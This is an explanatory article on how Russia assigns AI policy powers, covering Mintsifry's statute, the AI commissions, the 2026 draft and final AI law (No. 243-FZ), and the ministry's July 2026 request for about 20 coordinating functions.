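# The proposal to give Russia's digital ministry powers to coordinate AI adoption

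## Who ran AI policy in Russia before late 2025

On 3 November 2026 the Russian cabinet was due to consider a draft resolution that would give the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (Mintsifry) the task of coordinating in detail how the country adopts artificial intelligence (AI). The draft would add this task to a government resolution of 2 June 2008, according to Kommersant's *Правительство рассмотрит расширение полномочий Минцифры по координации ИИ* (2026).

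That resolution, No. 418, contains the ministry's statute, which lists what the ministry may do. Mintsifry was in charge of AI policy until 2019, when the Ministry of Economic Development took over. Mintsifry regained the lead in September 2024, though some of the work on research stayed with the economic ministry.

### How a Russian ministry gets its powers

Russian legal acts are ranked, and an act may not contradict one that ranks above it. The constitution ranks highest, followed by federal constitutional laws, which govern a few subjects, including the government itself. Ordinary federal laws, which parliament passes and the president signs, rank next. The president's decrees rank below federal laws, followed by acts of the government (the cabinet under the prime minister) and then orders of individual ministries.

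The government itself issues two kinds of legal act. A resolution (*postanovlenie*) sets general rules, which stay in force until the government changes them. A directive (*rasporyazhenie*), whose number ends in "-r", settles one matter, such as a payment or the membership of a committee. In October 2023, for example, the Russian government (2023) used Directive No. 2715-r to fund grants to six research centres. In March 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed Directive No. 435-r to appoint the members of an AI subcommission, as the law firm KKMP reported in *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026). The 2026 proposal took the form of a resolution because a ministry's standing functions are set by general rules.

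The president decides by decree which ministries exist. The government then approves a statute (*polozhenie*) for each one, except those that answer directly to the president, such as the Ministry of Defence. In 2004, for example, Vladimir Putin signed a decree on the structure of the executive on 9 March, and the government approved the powers of a new Ministry of Culture and Mass Communications on 6 April (Golovanov, 2004, *New Structure of Regulatory Bodies*).

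A ministry's statute typically opens with the fields in which it makes state policy and carries out "normative legal regulation", the standard Russian phrase for writing binding rules. It then lists the ministry's powers, including which drafts it submits to the cabinet and on which subjects the minister may issue orders without going to the cabinet. The wording matters to officials because the ministry has no clear right to act on a subject missing from the list. Even so, the government routinely amends these statutes. Three days after approving Mintsifry's statute, it approved one for the Ministry of Industry and Trade in its resolution *О Министерстве промышленности и торговли Российской Федерации* (2008), which it had amended ten times by the end of February 2010.

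Putin's Decree No. 314 of March 2004 divided the federal executive into ministries, services and agencies and put the ministries in charge of the other two, according to Garant's *Monitoring of the Federal Legislation dated 10.03.2004* (2004). Ministries make policy and write rules; services inspect, license and punish; and agencies manage state property and provide public services. A ministry does not normally inspect anyone, but the president or the government can make an exception.

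The nearest example is Roskomnadzor, the communications watchdog, a federal service under Mintsifry. According to its *Historical Background*, it issues licences and permits, supervises telecommunications, information technology and mass communications, and has 75 regional offices. Its published list of powers begins with checking whether the media obey the law and whether telecoms operators meet the requirements for building networks and routing traffic.

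Mintsifry had asked to become the authorised body for normative legal regulation of AI, a rule-writing role, as Vedomosti reported in *За Минцифры могут закрепить полномочия по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Press headlines about the ministry and AI tend to blur the distinction between writing rules and enforcing them. In July 2026 a headline by Antipov (2026), *Минцифры готовят роль главного регулятора ИИ в России*, described the ministry as Russia's future "main regulator" of AI. In November a subheading in CNews' *Минцифра получит полномочия координировать внедрение ИИ в России* (2026) used the phrase "single centre of regulation". An English-speaking reader may take these phrases to mean an office with inspectors and the power to fine. The cabinet could not create new fines for AI companies by amending a ministry's statute, because penalties of that kind need a law.

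### Mintsifry before the proposal

The ministry's statute, Resolution No. 418, dates from 2008. Until 2018 the ministry was called the Ministry of Telecom and Mass Communications. Putin turned it into a digital ministry by decree in May of that year, and Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, said it would drive "Russia's digital agenda", according to RT's *Russia reforms government, introduces digital development ministry*. The statute remained in force with amendments, and Rosstat's *Pasport KPM*, an official programme document with targets for 2024 to 2026, still cites it as the basis of the ministry's functions. Maksut Shadayev heads the ministry.

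The digital ministry's responsibilities were those of a communications and IT department. The Cyber Policy Portal's *Министерство цифрового развития, связи и массовых коммуникаций Российской Федерации* lists telecommunications, including the allocation of radio frequencies; the post; information technology, including the state's own information resources; personal data; internet governance; and mass media. The list has no separate entry for AI. The ministry could treat AI as a branch of information technology, which gave it some basis for working on it but no obvious authority over how a health or transport ministry used AI in its own field.

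In December 2020, when another ministry led on AI policy, Mintsifry released a preliminary list of AI projects for four ministries to carry out, as the American research organisation CNA noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021).

### The Ministry of Economic Development takes the lead

In October 2019, Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy, which runs to 2030, by the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*. Within weeks, responsibility for AI was passing from the digital ministry, Mintsifry, to the Ministry of Economic Development. In Interfax's *Russian Econ Ministry creating artificial intelligence dept*, Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy economic development minister, explained that officials had at first classed AI as an "end-to-end" digital technology, one used across industries. She said AI had since become more important to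 the economy, and the goals of the planned federal AI project now matched those of her ministry. The economic ministry rebuilt one of its departments around AI and innovation and put Pavel Khristenko in charge.

The ministry described its new role in a notice on its website, *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the notice in March 2021 and dates it to 4 December 2019 in its *Translation Snapshot Russian AI Policies*. That date can be right only for a first version, which the ministry presumably updated later, because the notice names Maxim Reshetnikov as minister and he took office in January 2020. Tarasenko's slides from October 2019, *Искусственный интеллект* (2019), still list his predecessor, Maxim Oreshkin, in that role.

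The phrase "main AI policymaking body", which often accompanies this notice, is CSET's summary. The ministry made the narrower claim that the government had made it responsible for drawing up the federal AI project, the spending programme that was to carry out the strategy. The ministry said it would also coordinate a "roadmap" for AI as a high-tech field, which would combine the results of the federal project with measures by Sberbank, the large state-controlled bank, and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund that brings in outside investors.

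The government added an AI subcommittee to its commission on digital development by Resolution No. 1500 of 23 November 2019. Reshetnikov chaired it jointly with Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank. Its members were to consider proposals on AI, coordinate the federal project, and help carry out the roadmap and the government's agreements with Sberbank and the investment fund. The agreement with Sberbank said that the bank would prepare the roadmap and the government would approve it, so Gref co-chaired the body that oversaw a plan his own bank had written.

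The ministry had expected the federal project to be approved in December 2019. It was still unapproved in July 2020, when Putin told the cabinet to approve it by the autumn and fund it from the national programme "Digital Economy", and the ministry announced its adoption on 27 August, according to CNA's *AI in Russia* (2020). The project's official description, *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), gives its term as 2021 to 2024 and names Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko as curator and Tarasenko as head.

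Mintsifry always had some role in AI policy. Another ministry directed the AI project, but the project was part of the "Digital Economy" programme, whose spending was overseen by an official at Mintsifry. Interfax (2026) reports that this official, Karetskaya, had run the ministry's finance department since August 2020 and is now a deputy minister there.

The Ministry of Economic Development did much of the work expected of a lead ministry. It wrote a concept for regulating AI and robotics, according to Made in Russia's *Russian Federation has created a concept for the regulation of artificial intelligence*. In August 2020 the government approved a concept of this kind, covering the years to 2024, by Directive No. 2129-r, *Об утверждении Концепции развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2020). A directive was suitable because the concept was a statement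 of intentions, but the rules themselves still required other acts. The ministry also helped with "experimental legal regimes", or sandboxes, in which a company may test a technology under relaxed rules. Another issue of CNA's *AI in Russia* (2020) reported deputy minister Vladislav Fedulov's explanation of the procedure that August. A company works out the regime it wants, then submits documents to show that the regime is feasible and useful to consumers. By January 2021 the ministry had drafted seven government resolutions on AI subsidies, according to a news report that CSET translated as *Draft resolutions have been prepared concerning the allocation of 16.5 billion rubles* (2021).

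The ministry also approved methods for calculating several of the federal project's indicators in Order No. 407 of 2 July 2021, *Об утверждении отдельных методик расчета показателей федерального проекта «Искусственный интеллект»* (2021). One indicator was the number of people who had completed further professional training in AI or a related field with the help of personal digital certificates. The ministry (2021) amended the methods in October by Order No. 639. The officials responsible for the project's results had therefore also written the rules for calculating them. This is common in Russian state programmes, but it gives outsiders a reason to read the reported figures with care.

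### The headquarters of July 2023

The government set up the Headquarters for Control over the Implementation of the Instructions of the President and the Government in the Field of AI to check whether ministries were doing what Putin had asked of them on AI. It was created by a government instruction of 21 July 2023, No. DCH-P10-8881, according to *Operational headquarters* on the National portal in the field of AI. The first letters of the number match Chernyshenko's initials. Such an instruction is a working order within the executive, so the headquarters could press ministries to move faster but had no power to make rules.

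The headquarters' members were the heads of digital transformation in federal bodies and people from business and academia. The portal lists achievements made "with the participation of" the headquarters, including the choice of a second wave of AI research centres, an updated national strategy and the first calculation of an "intellectual maturity index". It is hard to tell how much of this the headquarters did itself. In 2023, Reshetnikov told Putin that the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Center would hold the contest for six new university centres, ITMO News reported.

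By October 2023, the Ministry of Economic Development and the digital ministry, Mintsifry, were sharing the supervision of AI funding. In a directive on research grants that month, the Russian government told a state fund for small innovative firms to report to the Ministry of Economic Development on one allocation, and told Mintsifry to check how recipients spent another.

### The transfer of September 2024

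Responsibility for AI moved again in 2024, from the Ministry of Economic Development to Mintsifry. On 1 August, the government's National Center for Artificial Intelligence Development announced that the prime minister had signed an order making Mintsifry the federal body responsible for the "high-tech direction" of AI. The order took effect on 1 September, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024).

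A "high-tech direction" is narrower than AI policy as a whole. It is a field in which the cabinet signs agreements of intent with large companies and puts a deputy prime minister in charge, as Interfax described in *Russian Deputy PM Manturov to oversee matters to develop individual high-tech areas* (2024). DataGuidance does not mention the federal AI project, but that project was closely connected to the AI direction because the Ministry of Economic Development had defined the direction's roadmap in 2019 to include the project's results.

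The first federal project was about to end anyway. In 2025 Russia launched a new national project, "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State", which includes a federal AI project running to 2030, according to the consultancy Kesarev's *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025). Mintsifry's officials work on that national project, and in July 2026 the ministry tied its request for new powers to the federal AI project within it, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минцифры наделяется полномочиями по развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The order in force from 1 September 2024 is therefore the best-documented point at which Mintsifry took over. It is less certain whether the first federal project formally moved to the ministry then, or whether Mintsifry started with the new one in 2025.

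The Ministry of Economic Development kept a role in research. Three months after the transfer, it was drafting a government resolution on how to form a unified programme of AI research and development, covering subjects from machine-learning algorithms to human interaction with AI, according to www1.ru's *Unified AI Research Program to be Launched in Russia* (2024). Later that December, the Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed technology development body, announced a new division to coordinate AI science for the government from early 2025. www1.ru's *Curator of AI Development Appointed in Russia* (2024) reports that the division would select new research centres, coordinate existing ones and develop training for scientists, supervised by the Ministry of Economic Development. Both were still plans when reported, but they date from after the transfer, so the government evidently did not intend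 Mintsifry to take over everything. Reshetnikov also has a seat on the AI subcommission of March 2026, as KKMP noted.

Above both ministries, oversight had passed from Chernyshenko to another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko. The National portal in the field of AI's *National strategy* lists him as curator of the federal AI project, on a page that advertises a forum in October 2024. In June 2025 the government decided to create an AI Development Center and assigned Grigorenko to coordinate it as well. The center was to identify AI systems that worked, help others copy them, and align the efforts of the state, business and the regions, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025). Mintsifry would seek a similar coordinating role a year later.

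None of these bodies had a general AI law to apply. According to Kesarev, Russia still lacked comprehensive AI-specific rules in August 2025, and a working group in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had started work on the question only that spring.

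## New AI commissions and a draft AI law, from November 2025

On 19 November 2025, at the international AI conference AI Journey, Vladimir Putin told the government and the Presidential Administration, his staff office, to create a headquarters to lead AI in Russia. According to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), he said the government already had an analytical centre, formally under Mintsifry, but that the centre lacked the administrative resources to manage the field. He wanted a body that could set tasks, get them done and check the results.

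Putin was probably referring to the AI Development Center, which the government had decided to create that June. Such a centre can collect information and give advice, but it cannot give orders to the health minister. Mintsifry had a similar problem because it has the same rank as the ministries whose use of AI it was supposed to promote. The government had already tried to press ministries from above with its July 2023 headquarters, and Putin's request for a new one suggests he thought that effort was too weak.

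In the same speech Putin told the government and the heads of the regions to draw up a national plan for introducing generative AI, covering each industry and region. He said that by 2030 all key industries should use AI products, and most management and production processes should use AI assistants and agents. The instruction followed from the national AI strategy's target for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles in total to Russia's GDP by 2030.

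Putin also told the government, ministries and agencies to report in full for the first time in March 2026 on how the economy, social services and regions were using AI. The speed of adoption was to become the most important indicator in the annual ranking of regions on digital transformation, which gave governors a reason to show progress.

### Three levels of coordination

By March 2026 the single headquarters that Putin proposed in his speech had become a three-level system. KKMP describes the Presidential Commission on AI Development, at the top, as the "unified headquarters". The commission already existed when Mikhail Mishustin signed the directive on the AI subcommission's membership on 6 March. Unlike the analytical centre under Mintsifry, the commission is attached to the president, so it can bring together bodies that the prime minister does not fully control, such as the Ministry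 of Defence and the Federal Security Service (FSB).

The AI subcommission is one level below, inside the government. Its chair, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, is also the government's chief of staff, so he runs the office that prepares the cabinet's business. The members include eight ministers, responsible for industry and trade, education, agriculture, health, economic development, science and higher education, energy, and digital development. Andrei Vorobyov, the governor of the Moscow Region, is also a member, as are representatives of the finance, justice and defence ministries, the FSB and the Moscow city government.

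Everyone on KKMP's list comes from a state body. In 2019, by contrast, Herman Gref of Sberbank co-chaired the government's AI subcommittee. Sberbank and the other large developers still have many ways to reach ministers, but the list gives them no formal seat in the group that sets priorities and proposes state support for their industry.

KKMP calls the subcommission's work "operational and applied". The subcommission coordinates AI adoption in the economy, social services and public administration, and reconciles the work of federal agencies. It also chooses priority areas, develops criteria for Russian AI models, and prepares plans for AI data centres and state support measures.

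In each region, the governor or other regional head leads a similar interagency group. These groups coordinate adoption locally, collect proposals and send them to the federal subcommission, which passes priorities down to the regions.

### What the commissions left for a ministry to do

The subcommission's members have other jobs. They can agree that Russia needs criteria for domestic AI models, but somebody has to write the criteria, send them to the FSB and the industry ministry for comment, deal with the objections and turn the result into a resolution that the cabinet can adopt. Afterwards, somebody has to answer companies that ask whether their models qualify.

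The same is true of the other tasks. To choose priority areas, the members need comparable figures from every ministry and region on what AI they use and with what results. A plan for data centres needs estimates of electricity demand, which the energy ministry has to check. Once the subcommission agrees on a form of state support, officials must draft the rules for paying it and then track how the money is spent.

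This is ordinary ministry work, and Mintsifry was the obvious place for it after it took the lead on AI in September 2024. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the functions the ministry requested in July 2026 included coordinating AI adoption in public administration and key industries. That is very close to the subcommission's first task. The two can coexist if the ministry prepares and follows up decisions while Grigorenko's group settles disputes between ministers. The overlap also means that the ministry's influence will depend on how often Grigorenko backs it, since a statute does not make one minister senior to another.

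### The draft of March 2026

Mintsifry was meanwhile drafting a general AI law. It held a consultation on the draft from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*. The draft's title referred to the "fundamentals of state regulation" of the fields where people use AI, and the ministry planned for the law to take effect on 1 September 2027.

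The law firm BGP Litigation reviewed the draft law in *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). The draft covered AI from development to everyday use, except in defence and state security. It gave separate duties to model developers, AI system operators, AI service owners and users, according to how much each could influence the result.

Developers would have had to remove features that could lead to discrimination, model the likely risks, and document how a model worked and its limits. Operators would have had to test whether people could use their systems for illegal purposes, keep a record of incidents, and name the staff responsible for safety. If an operator found a threat to life, health, property, the environment or state security, it would have had to suspend the system at once.

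The owner of a service such as a chatbot would have had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious, and limit the generation of illegal content. Services with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia would also have had to keep users' data and messages in Russia for six months, according to *Новые законы в России* (2026), a legal review by the Gaidar Institute, an economic research institute in Moscow. The draft would also have barred users from bypassing a system's safeguards. BGP thought this would cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads, but noted that the draft did not define where permitted use ended.

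The draft also let citizens ask for an explanation and a human review of automated decisions that affected their rights. In cases chosen by the government, companies would have had to offer a service without AI. BGP warned that this would be expensive for banks, telecoms firms and online shops that had already cut their human customer service.

BGP found the draft weaker than existing law on automated decisions. The personal data law generally bans basing decisions with legal consequences only on automated processing, unless the person consents in writing. The draft required only notice and a chance to appeal.

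The draft law would have required service owners to put a warning, readable by both people and machines, into AI-generated audio and video. Social networks with 100,000 daily users would have had to look for unlabelled synthetic material themselves and delete it or warn their users.

Under the draft law, each party from the developer to the service owner would have been liable for harm caused by defects it could have found with reasonable care, unless it had taken steps to prevent the harm. An operator that paid compensation could have reclaimed the money from a developer at fault. The draft left the penalties to later legislation.

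Finally, the draft created a register of "trusted" models, the only ones allowed to run in state information systems and in important critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations. To qualify, a model had to meet security requirements set by the FSB and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which oversees information security. It also had to process data only in Russia and meet the quality standards of the industry concerned. Ministries, state corporations or the Bank of Russia would have written those standards, and BGP could not see how a model used in several industries would prove that it met all of them.

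It is less clear which authority the draft put in charge. Digital Policy Alert files it under "Artificial Intelligence authority governance", which suggests a designated authority. BGP describes "authorised" federal bodies in the plural and names none for general oversight. These bodies would have collected information on incidents, assessed the damage and forecast new threats, and could have started unscheduled inspections of operators and issued binding orders to fix violations. The March draft therefore came much closer to creating an AI regulator in the usual English sense than anything that followed, but BGP's account does not show that Mintsifry would have been that regulator.

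### The rewrite of June 2026

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which reviews changes to civil law, objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The drafters later removed the ban on cross-border AI services and the provisions on trusted models, liability and copyright in works made with AI. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes these cuts to the council's criticism.

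The council's objections explain the changes to copyright and liability better than those to compulsory labelling and the trusted register. These last two measures burdened industry, and the government had by then decided to present the law as support. On 22 June 2026 RT, citing Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported a new version that moved from strict regulation to stimulating the industry. Retitled "On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies", it concentrated on large models with more than 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model responds. Chulpan Gossamova, who heads the non-profit organisation Digital Economy, welcomed the change because it spared small systems from excessive regulation.

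The same day, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) was less favourable, reporting that labelling had become optional and that the government had left copyright, training on protected data, liability, data centres and cross-border models to later acts. The law parliament adopted does address training on protected works, so that issue was either restored to the text or never fully removed.

The government submitted the bill to the State Duma on 25 June, Vedomosti reported. The deputies passed it in all three readings within two days, according to CNews, and finished on 8 July, 13 days after the bill was submitted. Valentin Malykh, who heads the language-model centre at MWS AI, part of the telecoms company MTS, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that bills in that Duma took about half a year on average.

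The Federation Council, the upper house, approved the law on 17 July, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Putin signed it, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The draft AI law became Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the Duma, stressed that the AI law was a framework law and that the government would now prepare the acts needed to apply it. According to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), he promised that the chamber would keep control of the process and return to the main provisions before the end of the year.

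### What Federal Law No. 243-FZ requires

The law has only 13 articles (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). It defines AI in general but regulates only "large foundation models". To count as one, a program must have at least 1 billion parameters, learn from data, perform many intellectual tasks at a human level or above, and serve as a base for other software. Thotahewage and Tarasenko give YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples. Denuo notes that the models businesses use are much larger than the minimum, starting at about 3 billion parameters, so the threshold excludes few general-purpose models.

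The definition leaves out most specialised AI. The Gaidar Institute cites a bank's system for assessing borrowers and a factory's system for spotting defective goods. Mistakes by such systems can harm a person's property rights or a product's safety. The European Union's AI law, by contrast, sets stricter requirements for riskier uses. The March draft had also tied a company's obligations to the likelihood and scale of harm.

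The draft law centres on two special statuses, "sovereign" and "national", which a large Russian model can obtain. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists the conditions that apply to both. The developer must be a Russian company in which the state or a Russian citizen with no other nationality controls more than half of the votes. The model must answer requests and store data in data centres in Russia owned by a Russian entity. It must also pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

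The developer of a sovereign model must do every stage of the work itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may be built on open-source components, including foreign ones. Denuo mentions the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, which many companies already use as a base.

Roman Kuznetsov of Mintsifry named Yandex's YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat as examples, one for each status, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The newspaper's wording is ambiguous, but YandexGPT is probably the example of a national model and GigaChat of a sovereign one. Neither model had received either status, because the government had not yet set up the procedure for granting them.

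Developers who obtain a status gain access to state support, which may include money, property and guarantees. They may also train their models on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. The Gaidar Institute objects that authors whose works are openly available cannot refuse this use, although they can in the EU, and have no right to learn that a developer has used their work. In return for these benefits, developers must secure their models, set rules for operating them and keep technical documentation.

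Other companies have lighter duties. Anyone who offers a large model to users must tell them who owns the rights to what it produces. Owners of models and of large social platforms must give users a way to label AI-generated material, but labelling is optional. A platform counts as large at 500,000 Russian users a day. The Gaidar Institute concludes that a voluntary label gives no protection against deepfakes and fraud, because people who intend to deceive will not use it.

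### Is it a law of support or of restriction?

On 6 October 2026, when the law was already in force, Mishustin told the Digital Solutions forum that Putin had asked for regulation that would speed up the development and adoption of AI rather than hinder it, and that this was exactly the law's aim, according to RIA Novosti's *Мишустин рассказал, зачем нужен закон о поддержке ИИ* (2026). Grigorenko had put it more strongly in September, insisting in Vesti's *Григоренко сообщил детали нового закона* (2026) that the law introduced no bans at all.

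This is a fair description of the text as parliament passed it. The heaviest duties fall on developers who choose to apply for a status, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko confirm that the law does not prohibit foreign models. But it lets the government decide where only sovereign or national models may operate. The explanatory note mentions sensitive areas such as state information systems, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be longer. The government could therefore in effect ban foreign models for companies in a given field by resolution, even though the law itself does not ban them.

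The check on "values" gives officials similar discretion. The Gaidar Institute points out that nobody has yet set the criteria or named the people who will apply them, so developers cannot know whether a model will pass. The institute sees a risk of arbitrary decisions and corruption. Whether the law helps or restricts the industry therefore depends largely on documents the government was still writing in autumn 2026.

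### The law's status in December 2026

The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the parts that matter most to companies start on 1 March 2027, including the rules on labelling, the use of copyrighted works for training and the duties of sovereign and national developers. If the government reserves a field for Russian models, other models already in use there on 1 March 2027 may stay until 1 September 2032, as long as their data remains in Russia. Companies can be liable for breaking the law, but as of August the authorities had set no specific penalties.

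In October Mintsifry announced that it was preparing six government resolutions to fill in the details, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Sergei Karpovich of the IT company T1 told the newspaper that this was the most promising way to regulate AI, because secondary rules are easier to update than a law. This approach also shifts much of the decision-making from parliament to the officials who draft those rules.

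In June, a group of experts published a separate draft law, "On the Safe Use of AI Systems", which revived some of the ideas that the government had dropped that month. It would create a register of trusted systems, let people refuse to deal with AI in certain cases and require a human to review important decisions. The experts' draft has no official standing so far. The argument over protecting citizens, which the March draft had tried to settle, therefore did not end with the adoption of a law on supporting developers.

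### Whether the ministry's powers depend on the law

Mintsifry could receive its new functions without Federal Law No. 243-FZ, because the government can amend the ministry's statute by resolution. The ministry published its proposed amendments on 3 July, when the AI bill had been in the Duma for eight days and had not passed any readings. Its press service told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the changes would produce a common approach to AI in public administration and bring existing documents into line with legislation. Only the second aim is tied to the law.

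The functions the ministry asked for are also wider than the law in one respect, because they cover AI as a whole and not only large foundation models. A hospital's program for reading X-rays would normally fall outside the law, but Mintsifry could still coordinate its introduction under an amended statute.

Sources disagree on whether the law itself gives the ministry a special position. The Moskva city news agency, in *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026), lists Mintsifry among the bodies whose powers the law defines and calls it "the authorised body in the field of artificial intelligence". The State Duma and Interfax summaries mention only "federal executive" bodies in general. sl.legal expected the ministry to become the primary AI regulator, but based this on the government's draft resolution, not the law.

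These accounts could be consistent if the law refers to an authorised body and leaves the government to name it. The amendment to the ministry's statute would then name the ministry as that body. In that case, the law would depend on the amendment more than the reverse, because the law assigns work to a body it doesn't name.

The law matters more for what the ministry could require of private companies. Mintsifry's statute can entitle it to draft rules and coordinate other agencies, but a company's duty to secure its model or offer a labelling function comes from the law. The March draft included unscheduled inspections and binding orders. Neither appears in the summaries of the final law by Denuo, Pepeliaev Group or sl.legal, and an amended statute would be a weak basis for bringing them back.

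According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko, the government's own powers under the law, including the power to reserve fields for Russian models, start on 1 March 2027. Mintsifry could begin coordinating other ministries as soon as the cabinet amended the ministry's statute, but the rules it was drafting on where companies must use Russian models could not bind anyone before that date.

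## The July 2026 draft: the powers requested and the arguments over them

Mintsifry posted its draft on 3 July 2026 on the federal portal where ministries publish draft legal acts for public comment. It is listed there as project 169063, according to Newslab's *Минцифры станет главным регулятором искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). The draft would add a general clause to the ministry's statute naming Mintsifry as the federal body responsible for making and carrying out state policy on AI and for regulating the field, along with a list of about 20 functions. The ministry wanted the changes to take effect on 1 September.

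### How many functions, and which

The figure of 20 appeared in a 4 July report by RBC, a Russian business news group. Antipov retold that report, as did *Минцифры сделают главным регулятором искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) on Life.ru, a website that acknowledges funding from Mintsifry. Newslab gives the same number. All three describe only some of the functions. The ministry's press service gave Rossiyskaya Gazeta a different selection on the day the ministry published the draft. Together these accounts name 15 separate tasks.

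| Task | In the press service's summary | In the July press accounts (Antipov, Life.ru, Newslab) |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI policy and rules | Yes, as "participation" | Yes |
| Approving other agencies' drafts on AI | No | Yes |
| Coordinating adoption in public administration and key industries | Yes | No |
| Choosing priority areas for adoption | Yes | No |
| Reviewing regional digital transformation programmes | Yes | No |
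| Writing recommendations for public-sector organisations | Yes | No |
| Proposing how to evaluate AI's effectiveness | Yes | No |
| Supporting the creation of large foundation models | Yes | No |
| Working out support for developers, including grants and tax breaks | No | Yes |
| Regulating access to state data for training models | No | Yes |
| Developing data centres | No | Yes |
| Providing AI on the state platform GosTech | Yes | Yes |
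| Training specialists | No | Yes |
| Reviewing educational standards | No | Yes |
| International cooperation | Yes | No |

The number 20 is therefore plausible. The remaining five or so functions may be subdivisions of the same tasks, since Russian statutes often split one subject into several numbered points.

The two selections share only two tasks. The press service left out the approval right, the tax breaks and the access to state data, the functions other ministries had most reason to dispute. It may only have wanted a short summary, but anyone who relied on it would have seen a ministry that coordinates and advises, rather than the regulator that RBC's readers would have seen.

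### Making policy and writing rules

The accounts also differ on how large a role Mintsifry would have in making policy. Sostav's *Минцифры может стать главным регулятором искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) reported that the ministry told the news agency TASS it might receive powers to participate in making state policy and in regulation. Newslab and Antipov say the ministry would form the policy itself.

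The second version is closer to the usual opening of a ministry's statute. When a ministry only participates in a field, another ministry normally leads it, and by July 2026 no other candidate to lead on AI remained. "Participation" was probably an understated description of the same clause, though accurate in that the cabinet and parliament would still adopt the most important rules.

The clause would give Mintsifry a firmer legal basis for work it was already doing, such as writing a general AI law in March. Antipov explains that Russian legislation had never named a single regulator for AI. A government order had made Mintsifry responsible for AI as a "high-tech direction" but gave it no power to regulate the whole field. Antipov dates that order to 2022, while DataGuidance dates it to 2024.

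Other bodies therefore remained responsible for some areas of AI. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education handled educational standards in IT and AI, while FSTEC and the FSB handled security when operators of critical infrastructure introduced AI. Mintsifry coordinated some of this work as the operator of GosTech and the state's data management platform.

Antipov dates the start of the transfer to 2024, when Mintsifry took over leadership of the federal AI project from the Ministry of Economic Development. RBC's unnamed source said that much of the economic ministry's AI work had moved only a few months before the July 2026 draft. If so, Mintsifry had formally led on AI for well over a year before it took over much of the work.

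The general clause would not itself bind private companies. According to Sostav, the draft only divides powers between federal bodies and lays a foundation for later regulation, and adds no new requirements for the market. Mintsifry would draft most AI rules and could issue its own orders on subjects that a law or the cabinet had left to it. Companies would have to obey those later rules.

### Which drafts must pass through the ministry

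The approval right (*soglasovanie*) is the function most likely to change how other ministries work, but press reports differed on its scope. iXBT's *Искусственный интеллект в России будет регулировать Минцифры* (2026) reported that Mintsifry would approve other agencies' draft normative documents that affect the use and development of AI. Antipov and Newslab agree. CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026), which drew on the ministry's papers from the public consultation, described a broader right under which draft federal laws, acts of the president and the government, and "other documents" would all pass through Mintsifry, making it a single centre of control over AI.

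The two versions probably describe two different powers. A standard clause in the statutes of Russian ministries lets each ministry, on subjects within its field, submit to the cabinet draft federal laws, draft acts of the president and the government, and other documents that need a cabinet decision. The list in CNews has the same items in the same order. Once AI became one of Mintsifry's fields, this clause would let the ministry submit its own drafts on AI, but it would not require anyone else to send theirs to Mintsifry.

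As iXBT describes it, the separate approval right would cover three kinds of AI-related drafts from other federal agencies: bills prepared for the government, draft government resolutions, and orders to be signed by an agency's own head. It would apply to "normative" documents, meaning general rules, so a hospital's software contract or an agency's internal memo would not need Mintsifry's signature.

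A government resolution also has limits. The cabinet cannot require the president to obtain a minister's approval for a decree, or stop a Duma member from introducing a bill. CNews' phrase about all federal laws and presidential acts is therefore too broad if it means each would need Mintsifry's consent. The Bank of Russia, which regulates banks' use of AI, is independent of the government and writes its own rules, and regional parliaments pass their own laws.

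The government's rules of procedure already required agencies to send Mintsifry draft acts on the development and use of AI. Antipov describes this step as technical and says it did not make the ministry a regulator of the field. Under the July draft, the ministry would review such acts as the body in charge of AI.

Mintsifry's approval right would be stronger over ministers' own orders than over draft cabinet resolutions. If ministries disagree over a draft resolution, the ministry that wrote it can still submit it to the cabinet with a record of the dispute, and a deputy prime minister or the prime minister decides. Mintsifry's refusal would delay the resolution but might not stop it. A minister's own order doesn't go to the cabinet, so a missing approval is harder to get around. The Ministry of Justice has to register orders that affect citizens' rights or concern several agencies, and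 it can send back an order that lacks a required approval. For those orders, the approval right would work much like a veto unless a deputy prime minister stepped in.

### An illustration: a health ministry rule on diagnostic AI

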